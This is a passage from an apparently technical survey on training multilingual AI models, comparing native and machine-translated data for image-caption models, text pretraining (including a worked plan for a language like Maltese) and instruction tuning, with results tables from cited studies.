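These differences did not appear on Crossmodal-3600, where the three models found the right match about equally often when the captions were in English. Pouget and colleagues think tourists took most of the test's non-Western pictures, and note that 12 of the 100 pictures from the Arab world show cars. A developer who tests only on Crossmodal-3600 could therefore wrongly conclude that the English filter did no harm.

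### Meta CLIP 2

Researchers at Meta avoided both translation and scoring by a model. For *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025), they selected pairs by the words in the alt text, extending the method behind OpenAI's CLIP from English to more than 300 languages:

1. The researchers compile a list of words, word pairs and article titles for each language, mostly from its Wikipedia.
2. A detector identifies the language of each alt text, and a program searches the text for entries on that language's list.
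3. The program counts how many alt texts contain each entry.
4. If an entry's count c is below a threshold t, the program keeps every pair that contains it. If c is higher, it keeps each pair with probability t/c.

A pair with several listed words gets a chance of being kept for each one, and a pair with none is discarded. The researchers had previously set t at 170,000 for English, so that rare entries made up 6% of all matches. For every other language, they choose the t that gives rare entries the same 6% share.

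Suppose, with invented numbers, that *buna*, the Amharic word for coffee, occurs in 200,000 alt texts and *jebena* in 1,500. With t = 2,000, the program keeps all 1,500 pairs that mention jebena and about 2,000 (1%) of those that mention only coffee. With the English threshold of 170,000, it would keep about 170,000 (85%) of the coffee pairs, and those that mention jebena would be less than 1% of the pairs kept.

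In trials with a small model, separate lists and thresholds mainly helped English. They raised the ImageNet score from 62.1% with one merged list to 64.7%, compared with 67.5% for English data alone. Average scores in other languages rose by less than one point, though these averages may hide larger effects in individual languages.

English alt texts made up 44% of the data. To keep the amount of English constant while adding everything else, the researchers increased the number of pairs seen in training by a factor of 2.3, from 13 billion to 29 billion. They did this for two model sizes. In the table, the Crossmodal-3600 column shows how often the right caption ranked first for an image, averaged over 36 languages. CVQA, used here in the local languages, consists of questions that local annotators wrote about pictures from their own regions.

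| Model | Training data | Pairs seen | ImageNet | Crossmodal-3600 | CVQA | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | English | 13 billion | 79.5% | – | – | – |
| Smaller | All languages | 29 billion | 78.8% | 58.2% | 55.1% | – |
| Larger | English | 13 billion | 80.4% | – | – | 52.8% |
| Larger | All but English | 17 billion | 71.4% | 59.9% | 56.8% | 68.6% |
| Larger | All languages | 13 billion | 79.5% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 65.8% |
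| Larger | All languages | 29 billion | 81.3% | 64.3% | 57.4% | 69.0% |

The loss in English disappeared only with both the larger model and the additional pairs. English also helped the other languages, adding 4.4 points on Crossmodal-3600. Chuang and colleagues conclude that insufficient scale causes the curse of multilinguality in CLIP-type models, which fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that more languages need a somewhat larger model and more data. The experiment shows that other languages need not harm English. But it included no English-only model trained on 29 billion pairs, so it doesn't show whether other languages are a better use of the extra training than more English would be.

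The largest gain was on landmarks, where accuracy rose from 52.8% to 69.0%, perhaps because alt text often gives their names. On household objects it rose only from 37.2% to 37.9%, and on GeoDE it stayed at 93.4%.

The larger model also beat mSigLIP, which was trained on WebLI, by 1.5 points on Crossmodal-3600 and 7.6 on CVQA. Chuang and colleagues attribute these gains to alt texts written by native speakers. However, their selection method does not remove machine-translated pages, and a small Wikipedia full of machine translation would produce a poor word list.

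### How much English to include

Tschannen and colleagues took 90% of SigLIP 2's training pairs from English web pages and 10% from non-English pages, following advice from Pouget and colleagues on mixing data. SigLIP 2 scored 83.4% on ImageNet, compared with 80.8% for an mSigLIP model of the same size. But on Crossmodal-3600 it ranked the right caption first 57.5% of the time, compared with 62.8% for mSigLIP. The two models were also trained with different methods, so the mixture may not explain the whole difference.

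Languages with little data get very few examples from such a mixture. Swahili makes up 0.046% of Google's collection of 100 billion pairs. If Swahili had the same share of SigLIP 2's non-English data, about 3 million of the 40 billion training examples would have been in that language.

Wang and colleagues instead tested whether collecting more data helps. They trained each model on 100 billion examples, either 100 billion different image-caption pairs once or 10 billion pairs ten times. Models trained on the two collections did about equally well on the usual Western tests. With the larger collection, the biggest model ranked the right Bengali caption first 43.3% of the time, up from 38.8%, but its Arabic score rose only from 58.4% to 59.0%. A medium-sized model also improved at identifying where household photographs came from, with accuracy rising from 35.9% to 41.7%.

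They also raised the share of seven low-resource languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Māori, from a combined 0.8% of the data to 1% each. Average scores in the seven languages improved considerably, and scores in the other languages fell slightly. Māori had about 1 million pairs, so a 1% share of 100 billion examples means the model saw each pair about a thousand times. It is unclear from the seven-language average whether that much repetition still helped.

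### Combining alt text with translated descriptions

Alt text is often only a name or a few words, so a chatbot trained on it alone may learn to name things without learning to write full sentences. In *MELLA*, Gao, Fei and colleagues (2025) combined it with longer translated descriptions. They collected 6.8 million images from 24 websites in the regions where eight languages are spoken, and kept the alt text of images that had it. For the rest, a model described the picture in English, and DeepL or Google Translate translated the description into the local language.

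They then trained existing chatbots on the two kinds of text, separately and together. Keyword accuracy measures how many of the important words in native alt text, such as people's names, appear in the chatbot's answer. METEOR measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text, here a translated description. The table shows the results for one chatbot, InternVL2-8B, with both measures out of 100.

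| Added training data | Czech keywords | Czech METEOR | Arabic keywords | Arabic METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 26.1 |
| Translated descriptions | 1.8 | 15.6 | 3.2 | 37.9 |
| Native alt text | 17.7 | 0.6 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Both | 15.6 | 12.2 | 6.3 | 29.8 |

From alt text, the chatbot learned names that rarely appear in translated descriptions. In one case, the trained chatbot identified an Arab prince, while the original chatbot had only described his appearance. Combining alt text with translated descriptions kept most of the gain in keyword accuracy in both Czech and Arabic, though accuracy was still low. It also kept most of the METEOR gain in Czech, but only about a third of it in Arabic. A second chatbot gained less, with Czech keyword accuracy rising from 2.9 to 4.9.

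METEOR scores exaggerate the linguistic weakness that Gao and colleagues attribute to alt text. A chatbot trained on alt text gives short answers, which score badly against long reference descriptions even if the Czech is good. The references also came from the same translation process as the descriptions used in training, so METEOR rewards translationese.

MELLA's eight languages are Arabic, Czech, Hungarian, Korean, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese. The researchers call them low-resource because existing image-text datasets cover them poorly, but all eight have plenty of websites to crawl. Russian and Korean are in the second-highest of Joshi and colleagues' six resource classes. The same method would yield far less alt text in a language such as Chichewa.

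### What people leave unsaid in any language

Speakers of different languages mention different things, so captions in many languages may fill some of one another's gaps, but they may not supply information that almost everyone omits. People who post a photograph write "at the game today!" rather than "37 people standing behind a field", because readers rarely need the number. Kamath and colleagues looked for this kind of omitted information in LAION's English captions. They estimate that 1.7% usefully state a number, 0.2% describe what happens before or after the scene, 0.1% describe where one thing is relative to another, and 0.1% mention what is absent.

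They then tested one of Nguyen and colleagues' models, trained with translated captions from many languages, against a model of the same design trained on LAION's English captions.

| Training captions | Position | Absence | Counting | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.6% | 11.5% | 43.4% | 58.5% |
| Many languages, translated | 27.4% | 15.5% | 23.3% | 51.5% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 11.1% | 50.0% |

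Training on captions in other languages did not give the model the missing skills. The multilingual model did slightly better on absence, but still worse than guessing. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit this information, but the experiment does not establish that. The two models learned from different amounts of data, the counting pictures came from LAION, and translation may have removed some details. The researchers also did not count how often captions in other languages mention position or absence.

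The omissions are easier to correct when people write captions on request. With the instructions used for COCO, 2 of 100 new English captions mentioned something absent and 2 mentioned an earlier or later event. When the researchers explicitly asked for this information, the numbers rose to 52 and 44.

### Languages with too few images

Wang and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how large a crawl each language needs. They are rough because the researchers identified languages from a label in each web page's code, which can be wrong or missing. The last column applies the same shares to a crawl of 128 million pairs, the size Nguyen and colleagues used.

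| Language | Share of pairs | In 100 billion pairs | In 128 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.4% | 35 billion | 45 million |
| Hindi | 0.267% | 267 million | 342,000 |
| Bengali | 0.113% | 113 million | 145,000 |
| Swahili | 0.046% | 46 million | 59,000 |
| Telugu | 0.036% | 36 million | 46,000 |
| Māori | 0.001% | 1 million | 1,300 |

These are counts before filtering, which may remove four pairs in five. Gao and colleagues used roughly 100,000 pairs per language to train an existing chatbot further. Collecting that many in Hindi or Bengali requires a crawl of several hundred million pairs, and in Swahili or Telugu, one or two billion. Both sizes are within the range of public collections. Māori would require about 50 billion, more than any public collection contains.

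The figures omit Cusco Quechua because Google's language detection did not support it. Web captions are probably also too scarce for Greenlandic, whose share of web pages is about as small as Māori's share of image-text pairs, and for languages such as Dahalo and Warlpiri, which have almost no text online. Amharic is harder to judge because the published shares cover only languages in Crossmodal-3600. A builder can check whether there are enough usable Amharic captions by counting those in a sample of Re-LAION-5B and having a speaker read some of them.

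## Training text models on machine-translated documents

Pretraining a text model takes billions of tokens, and few languages have that much text. Machine translation can now produce more than a hundred times as much text in a language as crawlers have found on the web. But researchers still disagree about how useful translated text is for training. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which describes a Yiddish language model, lists its value compared with native text as an open question in adapting models to low-resource languages.

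### A corpus of 4.8 trillion translated tokens

*MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest open corpus of this kind for many European languages. The source text is 155 million English web pages, about 100 billion tokens, drawn at random from the pages that an automatic quality classifier had rated highest. Translating these pages into 36 languages produced 4.8 trillion tokens. The table compares some of the resulting token counts with those of HPLT 3.0, in billions.

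| Language | Translated | Native, in HPLT 3.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 178.4 | 1.0 | 182 |
| Irish | 167.0 | 1.1 | 153 |
| Basque | 127.9 | 3.2 | 40 |
| Icelandic | 152.1 | 6.1 | 25 |
| Danish | 122.0 | 62.7 | 1.9 |
| Swedish | 118.6 | 111.8 | 1.06 |
| Spanish | 104.3 | 659.0 | 0.16 |

Every language has roughly the same documents. Maltese has more tokens than Spanish mainly because the tokenizer is less suited to Maltese and splits its words into more pieces.

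The researchers translated the pages with Tower+, a language model specialised in translation, and with OPUS-MT and the similar HPLT-MT, which are much smaller models with 75 to 230 million parameters. The 9-billion-parameter version of Tower+ translated the pages into 16 languages, and the 72-billion-parameter version into five. The smaller models covered all 36 languages and were the only ones used for Maltese, Irish and Basque. They translate a sentence or a short passage at a time, so they cannot use the rest of the document to choose the right pronoun or keep a term consistent.

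The small translators need far less computing time. Tower+ took 3.1 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or about 150,000 for each language and version. Based on the running times that Idahl and colleagues give, the small translators took about 5,000 GPU-hours per language, though on different processors. One native speaker of each of seven languages rated translations of ten documents by six systems for quality. All seven ranked the larger Tower+ first, well ahead of OPUS-MT.

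### The gain on standard tests

To test whether the corpus is useful, the researchers trained some models on the translated text and others on HPLT 2.0, an earlier version of the native corpus. Each model had about 2 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The main comparison uses translations by OPUS-MT and averages scores on standard tests in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish.

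The models trained on translations needed 28 billion tokens to match the score that the native-trained models reached after 100 billion. When both had trained on 100 billion tokens, the models trained on translations scored about 15% higher in relative terms.

The English pages had passed a much stricter quality filter than the native ones, so the result doesn't show that translation itself helps. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering may explain the whole gain. DatologyAI's experiments also suggest that the choice of source text matters, since translations of carefully selected English documents helped much more than translations of random ones. Separating the effect of translation from that of filtering would require native text filtered as strictly as the English.

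That comparison matters most for languages like Danish, which have enough text to filter. Applying the same standard to 1 billion tokens of Maltese would leave very little. The realistic choice for Maltese is between a large amount of good English text translated into Maltese and a small amount of native text of mixed quality.

Nobody has tested the corpus in Maltese or the other languages where it adds the most. All five languages in the main comparison have at least 60 billion native tokens. Translated text could help Maltese more than Danish, because a model trained only on native Maltese text would soon run out of new text. It could also help less, because translation models have had less Maltese to learn from and probably make more mistakes. The researchers trained each model only once, so they cannot tell how much scores vary by chance.

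The gain does not seem to come from copies of test questions in the English pages. The researchers found about 35,000 pages that shared word sequences with the tests, but a small model trained without those pages did as well as one trained with them.

The translated corpus resembles the tests in subject matter. For each test question, the researchers searched both corpora for the 20 documents closest to it in meaning, as measured by a separate model. If the two corpora covered the subject equally well, about half of these documents would be translations. For ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, 82% were. For HellaSwag, a test of predicting how an everyday situation continues, 53% were. Most of these tests were first written in English, so translated English pages cover many of the same subjects. The check does not prove that this similarity raised the scores, but a model's lead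 on such tests may be a poor measure of how well it answers questions about life in Denmark.

### Fluency, idioms and local knowledge

Standard tests are also a poor measure of how well a model writes. Three Swedish models, each trained on the output of one of the three translators, scored almost the same, although people had rated the translations very differently. Most of the tests are multiple-choice, so awkward writing does not lower a model's score on them.

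Idahl and colleagues therefore had the models continue 100 sentence openings in each of five languages. Another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, compared each continuation with one by a native-trained model and picked the more fluent. This time the choice of translator mattered, and models trained on Tower+ translations scored higher than those trained on OPUS-MT translations. All the models trained on translations did at least as well as the native-trained models.

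In blind comparisons, people were less favorable to the translation-trained model. They more often preferred the native-trained model in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and the translation-trained one only in Bokmål, the more widely used of the two written forms of Norwegian. There were only 482 judgments, 243 of them in Swedish and 20 in Spanish, so several of these results could be due to chance. They are still a reason not to rely on an AI judge alone, especially one that may have learned from a lot of translated text.

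The clearest advantage for native text appeared in tests made for Norwegian. Throughout training, two models trained on native text outscored two trained on translations at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster NRK, many of them about Norway. The gap on idioms stayed about the same, so additional translated text did not close it.

This is to be expected, because a translator that follows the English word for word will never produce the Swedish idiom about the unplucked goose. A model trained on its output therefore has few chances to learn the idiom.

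The native-trained models also did better on the quiz and the idioms in Nynorsk, the less common written form, and on the average of all 33 Norwegian test configurations. Nynorsk has only 1.6 billion tokens in HPLT 3.0 and is the study's closest case to a low-resource language, although a model can learn much of it from Bokmål text because the two are so similar. The translation-trained models did better on Norwegian versions of two English tests, one of common sense and one of elementary science. Translated text seems to help with general knowledge and reasoning, and native text with idioms and local knowledge.

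### How translation flattens language

To study the effect of translation on language more closely, Kunz reversed the usual direction and chose English as the target, because detailed grammar tests exist for it. She trained small models on text that the model Gemma 3 27B had translated into English from 24 languages, and compared them with models trained on native English. Machines translate into English better than into most languages, so the losses she found are probably smaller than those in a low-resource language.

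The translations had a narrower vocabulary than native English. In 100 megabytes of text, native English contained about 836,000 different word forms, while the translations contained between 351,000 (from Kinyarwanda) and 611,000 (from Javanese).

The models trained on translations were also worse at predicting native English. Kunz measured this with perplexity, which comes from the model's average loss per token:

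perplexity = exp(average loss)

A model with a perplexity of 15 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. After training on 1 gigabyte of text, the model trained on native text had a perplexity of 15.3 on English web pages. The models trained on translations had perplexities from 21.0, for text translated from Swedish, to 26.0, for text translated from Ukrainian.

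The native-trained model had an advantage on the web pages because they came from the same corpus as its training text. On news, travel and textbook passages, the best translation-trained models were only 1.2 to 1.6 points behind it.

In the grammar test, models had to give a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one. With 100 megabytes of training text, some translation-trained models matched the native-trained one. With 1 gigabyte, the native-trained model scored 75.4% and the translation-trained models scored 69.0% to 74.4%. All the models improved with more training text, but the native-trained one improved the most.

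The better Gemma translated a language, the better the resulting model predicted native English, but translation quality was a poor guide to how well the model handled grammar. Grammar was more closely related to how similar the source language's sentence structure was to that of English (a correlation of 0.61 for models trained on 1 gigabyte of text). Models also predicted translations better when they came from languages similar to the model's own source language, another sign that translationese varies with the source language.

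Model developers might therefore get better grammar by translating from a related language. For Faroese, Icelandic might work better than English, although there is far less Icelandic text to translate. Kunz also suggests combining several source languages to make the text more varied. Both ideas are still proposals. Her 24 corpora differed in subject matter as well as source language, so some of the differences between the models may be unrelated to grammar.

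### Native text after translated text

A developer with a little native text can train a model on translated text first and finish with the native text, which may supply anything the translations lack. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, tested this approach in Indonesian and Tamil. They translated about 4 billion tokens of English with OPUS-MT and trained models with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters.

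| Training | Indonesian tokens | Tamil tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Native only | 4.3 billion native | 5.0 billion native |
| Translated only | 2.9 billion translated | 4.8 billion translated |
| Translated, then native | 2.9 billion translated, 1.0 billion native | 4.8 billion translated, 2.5 billion native |

Models trained first on translations and then on native text had lower loss on held-out native text than models trained only on the same amount of native text. In Tamil, they also had lower loss than models trained on twice as much native text. Larger models generally did better, including those trained only on translations, which suggests that they were learning more than the machine translator's quirks.

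Some of the gain comes from longer training. The continued Tamil models were trained on 7.3 billion tokens in total, and the native-only models on 5.0 billion. Developers can also train for longer by repeating native text, and training on it about four times reduces quality only slightly. A stricter test of translated text would compare it with native text repeated this way.

The Tamil result is surprising because the translator scored only 4.6 on BLEU, compared with 38.7 for Indonesian. BLEU compares a machine's translation with a person's translation of the same text:

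BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the machine's words that also appear in the person's translation, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. B lowers the score if the machine's translation is shorter than the person's, and otherwise equals 1. For example, a machine translation as long as the person's would score 4.6 if 30% of its words, 8% of its two-word sequences, 2.5% of its three-word sequences and 0.75% of its four-word sequences also appeared in the person's.

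A score this low usually indicates poor translation, but BLEU penalizes small errors heavily in Tamil, which adds several endings to a word where English would use separate words. If one ending differs from the reference, the whole word counts as wrong, along with every sequence of words that contains it, so scores for Tamil and Indonesian are not directly comparable. The experiment shows that a translator with a very low BLEU score can still produce useful training text, but not how bad a translator can be before its output does harm.

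The next table gives the results for the largest models. In the grammar test, models chose between a correct and an incorrect sentence, so guessing would score 50%. In the inference test, models judged whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test | Native only | Translated only | Translated, then native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian grammar | 57.4% | 49.7% | 54.5% |
| Indonesian sentiment | 63.7% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
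| Indonesian inference | 56.6% | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| Indonesian toxicity | 54.7% | 45.2% | 48.3% |
| Tamil grammar | 70.9% | 62.8% | 72.8% |
| Tamil sentiment | 86.2% | 90.6% | 92.1% |
| Tamil inference | 43.4% | 43.6% | 45.6% |

Native text improved grammar in both languages. The Indonesian model trained only on translations was no better than guessing, and 1 billion native tokens closed more than half of its gap to the native-only model.

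For every test except grammar, the researchers first trained the models on task examples they had translated from English. This probably favoured models that had already learned from translations. This training also accounts for much of the score on some tests, since a Tamil model with no pretraining reached 75.8% on sentiment.

Translated text worked worst for detecting toxic language. Training the translation-trained model on native text closed only 3.1 points of its 9.5-point gap with the native-only model. What counts as an insult depends on the culture, as with calling someone a dog in Arabic, and translated English text contains few examples of how Indonesians insult each other. The native-only model was also trained on more than four times as much native Indonesian text, so more native text might have narrowed the gap further.

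A much larger experiment produced a similar pattern. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) translated English educational web pages into nine languages and trained TransWebLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 1.5 trillion tokens. It averaged 44.4% on standard tests in Swahili, compared with 40.2% for Gemma, a Google model twice its size. In Welsh, TransWebLLM scored 38.7%, compared with 37.1% for a specialised model with 3 billion parameters.

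The model did badly on tests originally written in the language being tested. It scored 65.1% on French grammar and vocabulary, the lowest of the eight models tested. It scored 48.8%, about the same as guessing, on questions written by Indonesians about cause and effect in everyday Indonesian life.

The researchers then trained the model on another 90 billion tokens, half of them ordinary web text in the ten languages and half translations. The French score rose to 74.8% and the Indonesian score to 57.6%, while the average on standard tests outside English rose by only 0.9 points. The web text made up less than 3% of the model's total training data. Some of the improvement may have come from the subjects in the web text, because ordinary web pages cover much that educational pages leave out.

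In *Not Enough Data to Pre-train Your Language Model?*, Urbizu, San Vicente and colleagues (2023) translated Spanish text into Basque and tested their models on nine tasks. A model trained only on translations performed almost as well as one trained on native Basque text. Adding translations to the native text gave better results than native text alone.

The Indonesian, Tamil and TransWebLLM experiments began with translated text and added native text later. None of them compared this order with mixing the same texts from the start, so they show that adding native text helps, but not that it has to come last. Ending with native text is still a sensible default, since later training tends to strongly influence how a model writes.

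### Selecting and filtering what to translate

Simple English should be easier to translate, so Velasco and Roque also tried simplifying the English text first. They had a language model shorten sentences and replace rare words. For example, it turned a sentence about approaching challenges "with clarity and calm" into one about how staying calm helps people face them.

Simplifying the English text made the resulting models worse at predicting native text, at every size and in both languages. It reduced the number of different words in the English from 12.7 million to 9.6 million, and any reduction in errors did not make up for the lost variety. Results on other tests were mixed. The best Tamil grammar score, 76.0%, came from a model trained first on simplified text and then on native text. But simplifying billions of tokens is expensive, and the experiment gives little reason to do it.

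Removing bad translations afterwards works better. In *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data*, Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024) trained a very small model on native text and used it to calculate the perplexity of each translated document. They discarded documents with high perplexity, which indicates that a text is unlike native text. They trained new models on the rest, and finally on an additional 10% of native text. The table shows average accuracy on tests of language understanding.

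| Training text | Hindi | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 77.6% | 80.0% |
| Translated | 74.3% | 77.7% |
| Translated and filtered | 76.6% | 79.6% |
| Translated and filtered, then 10% native | 77.5% | 80.2% |

Filtering closed most of the gap between training on translated text and training on native text, and the extra native text closed nearly all of the rest. Gujarati had only 900 million native tokens, so the method can work with a corpus of that size. However, the models were tiny, with 85 million parameters for Hindi and 28 million for Gujarati, and the tests did not focus on idioms or local knowledge.

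The source language mattered here too. Doshi and colleagues translated Hindi and Gujarati documents into English and trained English models on the results. After filtering and additional native text, the model trained on translated Hindi averaged 70.3 on a set of English tests, close to the 70.9 of a model trained on native English. The model trained on translated Gujarati averaged 62.3. They suspect the gap arose because the translator was worse at Gujarati and because Hindi web pages contain more English expressions.

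Translation can also supply subjects that are missing from the native text. For *TransBERT*, Knafou, Mottin and colleagues (2026) translated 22 million English life-science abstracts into French, producing about five times as much text as the largest native French corpus in the field. Their model did best on 10 of 15 French medical datasets, and a model trained on that native corpus did best on none. The comparison is uneven because TransBERT also trained for much longer. Scientific abstracts suit translation because a French abstract about diabetes would make much the same points as an English one. A translated page about wedding customs would be a poor substitute for a native one because customs differ between cultures.

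### A plan for a language with 1 billion native tokens

Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens of native text, about as much as HPLT 3.0 has in Maltese, after removing text in the wrong language and obvious machine translations. She wants to train a model with 1 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, she should use about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 billion in total. Four passes over the native text would supply only 4 billion, so she fills the rest with translations. The amounts in this plan are reasonable starting points, not measured optimums.

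1. **Set aside native text for testing.** Before doing anything else, she puts 20 million tokens aside. She uses half to make decisions along the way and does not touch the other half until the end. She takes whole websites rather than random pages, because pages on one site often repeat each other, and removes close copies from the training text. The translator and the filter must not learn from this text either. Velasco and Roque held back 200 million tokens per language, but that would be a fifth of her corpus. She also asks speakers to write questions about idioms and local life, and keeps these out of training.

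2. **Check the translator.** Speakers read about 20 translated documents and mark what they cannot understand. If the translations are poor, she can use native text to improve the translator first. One common method is back-translation, in which a machine translates native sentences into English and the builder trains the translator to turn the English back into the original sentences. The translator then learns to produce sentences that people actually wrote. Luu, Soroa and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages through Monolingual Data and LLM*, clearly improved an English-to-Basque translator with the help of Basque text and a language model.

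3. **Choose the English documents.** She selects well-written pages on many subjects, especially those her native text lacks, such as medicine and science, and does not simplify them. She aims for 25 billion translated tokens. If her language resembles Maltese, this takes about 14 billion tokens of English. At the speeds reported for MultiSynt/MT, a small translator would need roughly 650 to 850 GPU-hours.

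4. **Filter the translations.** A small model trained on her native text gives each document a perplexity, and she discards the worst third, which leaves about 17 billion tokens. She ranks documents separately within each subject. Otherwise the filter might discard most medical pages simply because the native text contains few medical words.

5. **Train in two stages.** She builds the tokenizer from native text, so that it splits words sensibly, and then trains the model as follows:

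| Stage | Translated tokens | Native tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 billion | None | 16 billion |
| Second | 1 billion | 3 billion, in about three passes | 4 billion |

The second stage, like the second round of TransWebLLM's training, includes some translated text so that the model is less likely to forget what it learned in the first stage.

Before paying for the full run, she can test the plan on models with about 100 million parameters. One model trains only on native text, repeated four times. A second goes through the two stages, scaled down in proportion, and a third trains on the same texts as the second in random order. She compares their loss on the first half of the held-back text and asks speakers which model writes most naturally. If the native-only model does best on both, the translations are probably not worth using. If random order does better than the two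 stages, she should use it for the full run. Models this small may fail the questions about idioms and local life, so she may have to save those for the full model.

Many builders will prefer to start from an existing multilingual model, as Zamir and colleagues did for Chichewa and Māori. Such a model already has much of the general knowledge that translations would supply, so builders can use fewer translations and a larger share of native text. They should also keep some English in the training data, as Zamir and colleagues did. The other steps stay the same, except that builders can't freely choose the tokenizer.

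Developers who publish machine-translated documents should label each one as such. Idahl and colleagues label their corpus as synthetic because later crawls may collect it and developers may use it to train new translation models. In Maltese, with 182 translated tokens for every native one, an unlabelled copy could easily exceed the amount of text written by speakers.

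## Choosing instruction data and tests that show the difference

Instruction tuning takes far less data than pretraining. A few thousand requests and answers can be enough, so for many languages, native speakers could realistically write the whole set. Most developers instead translate examples from English, and they often test the model on translated questions too. The choice of test heavily affects whether examples written by native speakers seem worth the extra work.

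### Four ways to get instruction data

Suppose an English dataset contains the request "How do I make coffee for guests?", with an answer about a filter machine. A builder who needs Amharic examples has four main choices:

| Choice | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Translate everything | The English question, in Amharic | The answer about the filter machine, in Amharic |
| Translate only the request | The English question, in Amharic | A model writes a new answer in Amharic |
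| Rewrite the translated request | A model turns it into a question about, say, coffee for guests at Ethiopian Easter | A model writes a new answer in Amharic |
| Have speakers write both | Something a speaker wants to know, such as how long to roast the beans | The speaker's own answer |

Translating everything costs least, but some tasks no longer work after translation. An example that asks for corrections to a faulty sentence is useless if the translator fixes the mistakes. Having a model write the answers in Amharic avoids translated wording in them, provided its Amharic is natural, but the questions still come from English speakers.

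The best-known native-language instruction dataset is the Aya dataset. Volunteers around the world spent a year writing and editing its requests and answers in their own languages. The number of training examples varies widely by language, from 3,944 in Chinese and 3,854 in Spanish to 423 in Russian and 241 in German. The separate Aya Collection includes a lot of translated material, so builders who want native data should check which one they have.

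Some researchers argue that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and learns little from instruction tuning except what a good answer looks like. If they are right, translated instruction data should be good enough, because clumsy wording and foreign subjects in a few thousand examples would do little harm.

### Native and translated instructions compared

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, tested this argument in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They tuned eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, one language at a time. The native examples came from the Aya dataset. For comparison, they translated the same number of its English examples, once with Google Translate and once with the language model Command R.

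The table averages their results for the four largest models. The figures for translated data also average across the two translators. The last row gives the mean score per answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and the other rows are out of 100.

| Test | Origin of the questions | What the model produces | Native data | Translated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | Russian speakers | A short answer | 33.3 | 30.7 |
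| CMMLU | Chinese sources | A choice between options | 58.0 | 55.5 |
| XQuAD | English, translated by people | A short answer | 29.8 | 21.6 |
| MGSM | English, translated by people | The solution to a maths problem | 33.9 | 33.5 |
| MMLU | English, translated by a machine | A choice between options | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| 50 open questions | English, translated by people | A full answer, scored by GPT-4 Turbo | 3.9 | 2.8 |

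Native data did better on the two tests written in the language, and much better on XQuAD and the open questions, where the model has to write its answer. It made little difference on the translated maths problems and multiple-choice questions. A builder who tested only on MMLU would conclude that translated instructions were as good as native ones. Having professionals translate MMLU did not help to show the difference, as the scores were almost the same as on the machine-translated version.

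The large advantage for native data on the open questions is less reliable than it looks, because it came from translated questions and a single AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo. When Command R+ did the scoring instead, native data was only slightly ahead, and only for the larger models. On another 50 questions, which people had originally asked in the three languages, neither judge rated the native-tuned models higher. Chen and colleagues point out that the judges may also have been trained on translated instructions.

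They also report that the gap grows as models improve, particularly on tests that require writing. For each model they calculated

ΔS = S_native − ½(S_Command R + S_Google)

where S is the score after tuning on each kind of data, and correlated ΔS with S_native. But S_native is part of ΔS, so a model that happens to do well with native data raises both numbers at once. Some of the correlation comes from the formula.

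Builders who have only translated data can limit the damage by lowering the learning rate. At a hundredth of the normal rate, native and translated data gave almost the same results. The largest model scored between 33.4 and 33.6 on XQuAD with either, compared with 36.5 for native data and about 27 for translated data at the normal rate. The lower rate probably changed the model too little for the kind of data to matter much, so it also lost some of the benefit of native data.

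### Missing content or bad translation

Translated examples may give worse results because of their wording or because of their subjects. To separate these two causes, Chen and colleagues translated the native Chinese and Russian examples into English and back. The resulting text has been machine-translated twice but keeps the subjects that Chinese and Russian speakers chose to ask about.

On CMMLU, models trained on this round-trip data scored higher than models trained on data translated from English in all ten comparisons. With Google Translate, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.3 when trained on the original Chinese, 70.5 when trained on the round-trip version and 67.6 when trained on translated English examples. By that measure, the difference in content accounts for 2.9 of the 4.7 points lost. With Command R as the translator, it accounts for only 0.5 of 3.9 points. In Russian,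 the round-trip data gave higher scores in six of ten comparisons.

Chen and colleagues conclude that missing local knowledge may do more harm than translation errors. In the German caption experiment, however, translation quality accounted for about two-thirds of the loss. The tests partly explain the difference, since CMMLU's questions are about China and therefore favour training data on Chinese subjects. All three languages also have excellent machine translation, so translation errors could easily matter more in Amharic or Chichewa.

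In Russian, native data usually beat translated data on TyDi QA with only 423 examples, which a small group of speakers could write in a few weeks.

### Rewriting translated requests

In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) tried to improve translated requests without asking speakers to write new ones. They collected English requests from real users and translated 10,000 into each of 12 European languages, including German, Latvian, Basque and Welsh. Gemma 3 27B then rewrote the requests and answered them in the target language.

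One example is a request about food for Thanksgiving. The model makes the German more natural by replacing the English word with *Erntedankfest*, the German harvest festival. It adapts the request to German culture by changing the topic to Christmas in Germany, because Christmas matters more there. It makes the request harder by requesting a shopping list for side dishes.

The researchers tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each version plus the same set of other instruction data. The baseline used translated requests with answers generated by Gemma, so the experiment compares the second and third choices in the table of four. INCLUDE uses questions from local exams, and Global MMLU is a translated version of MMLU. The last two columns show how often GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answers to the baseline's.

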